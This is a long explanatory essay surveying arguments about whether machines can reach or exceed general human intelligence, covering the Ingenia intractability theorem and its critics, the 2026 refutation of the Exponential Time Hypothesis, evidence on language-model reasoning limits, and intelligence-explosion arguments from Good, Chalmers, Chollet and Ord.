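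They state this prediction in a testable form. They dismiss much of the existing benchmark evidence as compromised, but expect tests built from constantly renewed, unseen problems to show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026. On 27 October, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm discovered by one of the company's internal Claude models. The algorithm disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had based many other results. A model that could handle only what it had already seen would not have found it.

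Success at mathematics does not refute a narrower version of the prediction. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check a proof, while Landgrebe and Smith are mostly concerned with dialogue and other open-ended activity, in which people's intentions keep shifting. They also argue that machines will never acquire practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides most of what people do, because nobody could collect the data to train it. Success at mathematics does not refute that claim either.

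### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues assume computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, which implies that at least one program behaves as people do. They therefore avoid the question of whether complex systems have adequate models, and ask how hard it would be to find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour.

The argument involves a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in much better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and none contains errors or irrelevant details. She can use any machine learning method, including methods not yet invented. The only limit is that her program's length must not exceed a number K, which represents the available computer memory.

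Her target is also very low. Let n be the length of the description of a situation, b the number of behaviours the program could produce, and h the number of those that would be human-like in the situation. Ingenia needs a method that, with probability at least δ(n), finds a program whose behaviour in a randomly drawn situation satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{behaviour is human-like}] \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

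The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by ε(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be tiny, as long as they are "non-negligible", which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. Ingenia may therefore fail on most attempts, and even a successful program may be only slightly better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the AI-by-Learning problem, and their Ingenia Theorem is that it is intractable.

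### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for the same input, more than any computer could finish in a human lifetime.

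P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that researchers found a wide range of problems they already believed to be intractable were as hard as anything in NP, which helped establish NP-hardness as a sufficient reason for calling a problem intractable.

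The convention assumes that P and NP are different classes, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms only if the two classes differ.

Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard. They explain that Ingenia might succeed in trivially simple situations, but that any attempt to handle situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data.

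### How the proof works

To prove that a problem is hard, computer scientists often show that a fast method for solving it would also solve another problem that they already know to be hard. Such an argument is called a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human behaviour. It consists of a supply of examples, each made up of a string of n bits and a label that is either 0 or 1, together with a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

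- Some efficient program of size k or less predicts every label correctly.
- No program of size k or less predicts the labels more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

The task is to say which of the two cases holds. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. The number of possible programs is enormous, and someone who has looked for a pattern and failed may not have looked in the right place.

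The reduction begins by supposing that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Someone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance with it:

1. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as the "behaviour" that goes with it, and set the size limit K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
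3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If the best program does non-negligibly better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance in at least one attempt. If no program of the permitted size can beat chance, M cannot produce one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and every step takes polynomial time. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, AI-by-Learning must be at least as hard.

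Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built within the next few decades will be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They extend this conclusion to abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because engineers who could quickly build the pieces and fit them together would have a fast solution to the whole problem.

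They worry mainly about cognitive science, where some researchers treat AI systems as models of the mind or even use them in place of human participants in experiments. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest extend this concern to psychology, which they consider especially vulnerable because its theoretical foundations are weak and it neglects formal skills.

### Guerzhoy's objection

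Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof concerns the wrong data. In the AI-by-Learning problem, D is supposed to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction also requires M to work on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. A method that learned human behaviour very well might be useless on these artificial examples, and then the reduction would fail at its first step.

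The theorem does hold if AI-by-Learning means learning from every such distribution. But then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known at least since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, someone could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures" throughout, and the proof would work equally well. It would then show that learning to classify ImageNet pictures is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012. The same kind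 of substitution would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

Human behaviour, like photographs, has a great deal of structure. A record of people playing chess, for instance, contains almost nothing but legal moves. A learning method can use this structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no method has a bias that suits every possible problem, but Ingenia only needs one that suits human behaviour.

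Defenders of the theorem can reply that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy, who reports that van Rooij has suggested this restriction matters, answers that it still allows countless distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, including ones full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce.

He also considers repairing the proof by arguing that, because people can follow instructions, the record of their behaviour may include the results of arbitrary algorithms, some of them unlearnable. He doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too small. If they use pen and paper, their written steps could become part of the data and make the learning easier. And if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, a machine's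 failure to predict the output is weak evidence about its intelligence.

Guerzhoy leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. He says that a proof either way would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. His objection still defeats the theorem as an argument against AGI. A problem can be NP-hard in general while the particular cases people care about are easy, and van Rooij and colleagues never show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

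Existing systems also make van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion hard to accept. They say that the AI systems people build fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard, which is to do slightly better than chance. But language models usually give sensible replies to questions, which a random string of characters almost never does. They could respond that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex, and that current successes involve simple ones. However, the theorem does not establish at what size the difficulty becomes serious, and the situations people face are limited in length.

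Even a repaired theorem would apply only to machines that learn to behave as people do, and a machine can surpass people by behaving differently. When developers reward a model for correct answers in mathematics or programming, the reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have reached those answers in the same way, or at all.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture disproved in October 2026, concerned 3-SAT, one of the best-known NP-hard problems. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition mentions at most three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Some algorithms are faster, but according to the ETH, the running time of any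 algorithm must still grow exponentially with n.

A stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), held roughly that when each condition can mention more variables, no algorithm can do much better than trying every possible solution. In January 2026, *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* described SETH as well accepted and said researchers often used it as evidence that other problems were hard.

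OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted ETH, and Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, with a version formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Refuting ETH also refutes SETH, because SETH implies ETH. Anthropic's algorithm runs in 2<sup>o(n)</sup> steps, which means the exponent grows more slowly than n. It also counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

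An algorithm of this kind can still be extremely slow. If the exponent were √n, for example, an input with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), which is more than any computer could store. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting ETH does not establish that P equals NP.

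The Ingenia Theorem is therefore mathematically valid. Van Rooij and colleagues derive it from NP-hardness without relying on ETH. Perfect-vs-Chance is still NP-hard, and if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can solve AI-by-Learning for arbitrary data.

The refutation does weaken the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". If P and NP differ, the time needed for an NP-hard problem must eventually outgrow every polynomial, but it might do so very slowly. The function

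$$n^{\log_2 \log_2 n}$$

outgrows every polynomial, yet for n = 1,000 it comes to about nine billion, a number of steps that an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. By comparison, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. ETH would have ruled out such gentle growth for NP-hard problems, and researchers can no longer appeal to it. They could still adopt a weaker conjecture, for example that 3-SAT takes at least 2 to the power of √n steps, which would be quite enough to make the cost astronomical. But they would have to assume this in addition to NP-hardness.

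A proof that P equals NP would remove the theorem's obstacle to learning. A proof that they differ would confirm that no polynomial-time method can learn from every possible source of data, but it would leave Guerzhoy's question about human behaviour open.

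## Arguments that today's methods fall short and that no intelligence is general

Van Rooij and colleagues treat human intelligence as the standard a machine has to match. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think this is the wrong target because human intelligence is not general either. They also doubt that language models are the best route to highly capable machines. Either claim could be true without the other.

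### Whether people are specialists

People usually call human intelligence general for one of two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, and humanity as a whole can train specialists in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what people can do. In their view, evolution made people good at what helped them survive, such as moving and interpreting what they see. These skills feel easy but have proved much harder to build into machines than chess, which feels difficult. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

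Goldfeder and colleagues also use chess as their main example. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player in history, yet computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. They argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

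The example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible. It is weaker evidence about the breadth of human intelligence, since a person can do an enormous range of tasks while being mediocre at them by a machine's standards. It also gives little reason to hope that machines won't surpass people, because they already have in chess.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Imagine an algorithm that searches a finite set of options for one with a good score, checking a new option each time. Let f be the function that gives each option its score, and let d be the list of scores the algorithm has seen after m checks. For any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂,

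$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum covers every possible function f. In words, if all possible problems count equally, no search method does better on average than any other, including picking options at random.

A related result applies to learning. Suppose there are eight kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, and a learner has learned the answer for six of them. There are four possibilities for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both right in one case, one right in two and neither right in one, so it averages one out of two, the same as tossing a coin. Experience helps only if some possibilities are more likely than others, for example because mushrooms that look alike tend to be either all edible or all poisonous.

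Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no system can be good at every computable task. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks.

This is a sound objection if "general" means "good at literally everything", but few people mean that by AGI. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible function, and nearly all of them are patternless noise that nobody would want to learn. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simpler tasks more weight. The tasks people care about are also highly structured, as Guerzhoy pointed out in a reply to van Rooij and colleagues.

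Whether one system should handle all of those tasks is a practical question. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can hurt when they compete for the network's capacity. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what a specialised system can achieve. They don't expect one AI to predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialised systems would, unless it contains specialised parts. That exception weakens their argument considerably, because a system that passed each job to the right internal specialist would be general as far as its users were concerned.

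### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on the social network X in December 2025, accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

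Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is true of brains, but say it wouldn't matter if it were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The number of possible problems is enormous. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for producing a yes-or-no answer, a number with 309 digits.

Hassabis's standard seems too easy to meet, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would also be general in Turing's sense. Nothing could meet Goldfeder and colleagues' standard, so it is too hard. They disagree mostly about what "general" means, and neither view implies that machines will stay below human level.

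Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with an ambitious goal they call "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. Their paper therefore doesn't support the claim that machines will never surpass people.

### What current systems lack

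In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) is much more sceptical. He argues that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. If it is possible, he thinks that it is many key innovations away and that scaling up language models alone won't be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope that lets people avoid the technical details. He is not against AI as such, and notes that the systems that master games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with language models.

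Newport's essay is short and doesn't identify the missing innovations. People can also build something without knowing in advance how it will work. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, wrote in 2023 that what language models had begun to do "was not expected even a few years ago". Newport's point is a better argument against confident forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon than for the conclusion that it won't.

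In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a review of the field by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, they found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so although it can use the text it is given, it doesn't keep improving at a job through practice, as a new employee would.

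A second complaint is that models need too many examples and still generalise badly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that they generalise "dramatically worse than people", as The Yale Review reports. Researchers at Apple showed this by adding irrelevant details to simple word problems, which made all the models they tested do substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, regardless of the kiwis' size.

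Critics also say models don't understand the physical world. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI review, thinks they lack a conceptual model of reality and so have trouble reasoning about unfamiliar problems, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. LeCun and his co-authors want AI to learn "world models", which predict the consequences of actions and so allow a system to plan. These models would predict a compact summary of a situation instead of every pixel or word.

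The chapter on robotics in AAAI (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that text or video can teach all this. Writers leave out everyday knowledge that they expect readers to have, and a system that only watches can learn which events occur together but can't test what causes what. A robot can run such a test by pushing a cup and seeing what happens. But the same chapter says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building robots with human-level abilities.

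How much each gap matters depends on the task. A system without a body can prove a theorem but can't repair a boiler. A system that needs a million examples may still surpass people where examples are plentiful, but not where only a dozen exist. These gaps are good evidence that current systems fall short of AGI, but weaker evidence about future systems, because developers can change the methods.

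### Limits on data, chips and power

Developers have improved language models largely by using bigger networks, more text and more computing power. But people have written only so much text, chips take time to manufacture, and data centres need a great deal of electricity. These limits could make it too expensive to surpass human general intelligence, even though they don't set a maximum level of intelligence. The problem is worse if each further improvement takes a larger increase in resources.

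Developers can partly get around the shortage of text by rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, but this is much harder for open-ended work.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small improvements can also be worth more than they appear. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, then the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

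$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% chance of success, a model that is right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely register on a test of short questions, makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, so it illustrates the effect and does not forecast it. It also doesn't tell anyone what the next gain in accuracy will cost.

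### The AAAI survey

The AAAI review drew on a survey of the research community and the views of its 24 panel members, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Sceptics commonly cite the survey's finding that 76% of 475 researchers thought adding more computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, a figure reported in TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

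According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% came from companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robotics, for example, and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. The survey is therefore not representative of the field. Academics may know less than company staff about the newest systems, but they also have a smaller financial stake in the answer.

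The wording of the question matters more, because it was about scaling up the approaches of the time, not about whether AGI is possible, and it set no deadline. If developers reached AGI by adding continual learning to a language model, the 76% would have been right. The survey is also more than a year and a half old, so the respondents had not seen later systems.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

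LeCun also objects that language models produce text one piece at a time and can go wrong at every piece. If each step fails with probability e and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The best-known experiment on long tasks came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder:

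- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides without moving backwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
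- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write out their reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds scored close to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight discs.

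Two other results were more surprising. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They also failed at about the same difficulty when they were given the correct algorithm and only had to follow it.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three, yet models were scored zero for failing to solve it. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the output limit, and some models stopped early, explaining that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one almost every time, though he ran only a few trials.

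Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, and their main results still held. With ten discs, models typically made their first mistake within about 100 of the 1,023 moves, and Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well short of the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues compared letting models write programs to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find out what a model can do unaided, but a test of what an AI system can do should let it use a programming tool.

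Compounding errors partly explain why the models failed so suddenly. A model that gets 99.5% of its moves right will complete the five-disc puzzle 86% of the time, the eight-disc puzzle 28% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle less than 1% of the time, even though its grasp of the puzzle is the same in each case. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) shuffled the labels on ten discs, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and asked for the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, as Apple had found, and the results fitted a model in which small random errors add up.

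Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which numbers to add to a running total. Even the best model that answered directly fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models also made more frequent errors as the task went on, because seeing their earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

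Later that year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a fresh call to a language model for every move and had repeated answers compete until one was ahead by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has one wrong rival, the chance that the right answer wins is

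$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake is 99%. This works only if the errors are mostly independent, so the researchers also threw out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. Fairly small models without special reasoning training were good enough. But people had already divided the task into steps, and how to do that well automatically remains an open problem.

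Newer models still fail when puzzles get hard enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy dropped abruptly. They reason that a system using a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests shallow rules of thumb. But they also give the formula for how errors accumulate, which predicts a sharp collapse even for a system that follows the right algorithm.

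Small random errors can't explain the results on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, where the three-pair version takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training, which fits Sutskever's complaint about generalisation.

### The record of sceptical predictions

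Predictions that AI would fail at a particular task have often been wrong, but those about general intelligence as a whole have held up better so far, partly because they are harder to test.

- **1979:** In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He was wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess.
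- **2022:** LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", as The Yale Review reports. This still stands, but it has become difficult to test, because developers now also train leading models on images and reward them for solving problems.
- **2024:** LeCun argued in a lecture that the errors of language models grow exponentially with the length of their output. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it was a poor guide to what people could build. Reasoning and voting both reduce errors, and Meyerson and colleagues' system made more than a million correct moves in a row the following year.
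- **2025:** After Apple's experiment, Gary Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote". No model had matched people across nearly all cognitive tasks by December 2026, so this prediction also stands. His main reason has not aged as well. He pointed to the models' failure at the Tower of Hanoi, while conceding that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

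## Why machines might think better than people

Marcus's and LeCun's predictions are about particular kinds of machine. The argument that some machine could think better than people starts from the human brain, a physical object with limits that a computer doesn't have to share.

### Limits of the human brain

An adult brain fills about 1,300 cubic centimetres, and a much larger head would make childbirth more dangerous. The brain runs on only about 20 watts, but that is roughly a fifth of the energy a resting body uses, for about 2% of its weight. For most of human history, a bigger brain therefore meant finding more food. Signals in the brain are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres per second, and most neurons fire no more than a few hundred times a second.

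Engineers can fill a building with chips and supply it with a gigawatt of electricity, as much power as 50 million brains use. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, more than a million times faster than in any nerve. Bostrom wrote in Edge that an artificial neuron has a million-to-one speed advantage over a biological one. But a computer may need many operations to do the work of one neuron, so a machine would not necessarily think a million times faster.

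Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, not the greatest possible intelligence, so brains stop growing once the extra food and risk outweigh the benefits of being smarter. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound on intelligence. Bostrom goes further, calling humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" in a passage reproduced on organism.earth. He argues that people filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

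Removing the brain's limits would not be enough to produce greater intelligence. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, so organisation must matter as well as size. The argument makes it likely that intelligence could exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that does, and Landgrebe and Smith think building one is impossible.

### Speed, number and quality

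The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three possible forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is in practice beyond people, much as algebra is beyond chimpanzees.

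Speed and number multiply each other. If 10,000 copies of a system each work at ten times human speed for a month, they do

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 8{,}300$$

person-years of thinking. This holds only if the copies can divide the work. If a project takes ten months of human thought and each step depends on the one before, 10,000 copies finish no sooner than a single copy, which needs a month.

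The number of copies could be much larger. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity could support a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI can generate each day by the about 500,000 tokens a model produces on a task that would take a researcher a working day.

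This estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, but it might cost far more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand people. Chan and colleagues also doubt that quantity can always make up for quality, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

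The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of Chan's co-authors, has often emphasised another advantage of digital systems, their ability to copy and share what they learn. Every new surgeon has to train for years, but copying a trained AI's file to a second computer transfers everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can learn from different experiences at the same time and then average the changes to their weights, so that each benefits from what the others learned. But identical copies also have identical blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of copies gains from working together.

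### Good's and Chalmers's arguments

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at thinking would soon lead to machines far better still. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

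The argument does not show that a machine better than any one person at designing AI would also be better than the whole group that built it. Thousands of researchers contribute to a modern AI system. A machine could be a better designer than each of them yet fail to improve on their combined work, unless it was also much faster or many copies of it ran at once.

Chalmers divided the argument into separate premises so that critics would have to specify which one they reject:

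1. There will be AI, by which he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each step has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as war, lack of interest or a ban.

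Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can answer that evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps a lot of luck.

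The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but people can't improve the method to produce geniuses at will. Copying a brain into a computer might not be extendible either, because making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

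The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that the thesis could be false. Suppose one generation is 10% better than the last, the next improves by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, the total gain would be only about 21%.

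The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Chalmers anticipated part of this objection with a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. This version is easier to defend but establishes less, since a machine could become an extraordinary programmer without getting any better at making peace. Chalmers leaves open how strong such links are.

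### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, rejected the idea in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his main claims. He thinks intelligence depends on its situation, and that the brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In his view, a better brain alone would achieve little, because most of what people know is stored in their civilisation and the main limit on a clever person is usually their environment. He also argues, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own.

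That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisations routinely do things that no single person can. AI developers are organisations, and a group of AI systems could work as an organisation too. A machine could also start with human culture, since language models learn from a large part of what people have written.

Chollet also understates how much brains matter. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by human culture, but they don't learn physics. He is right, though, that thinking is often not what limits progress. A biologist waiting for cells to grow can't make them grow faster by being smarter.

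### When improvement feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement can speed up, slow down or continue at a steady rate, and a simple equation shows what separates these outcomes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes it as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where A is the ability of the AI systems doing the research, k is a constant, and the left side is the rate at which A improves. The exponent r measures how strongly present ability affects further progress. If r is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

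Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three are:

| r | Next three doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17, 24 and 34 months | Slowing |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | Exponential |
| 2 | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Runaway |

When r is 0.5, ability never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 2, the doubling times add up to 24 months, so A becomes infinite in the equation after two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Some limit that the equation leaves out would prevent it, and what matters is how far A has risen by then.

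### Estimates of the returns to research

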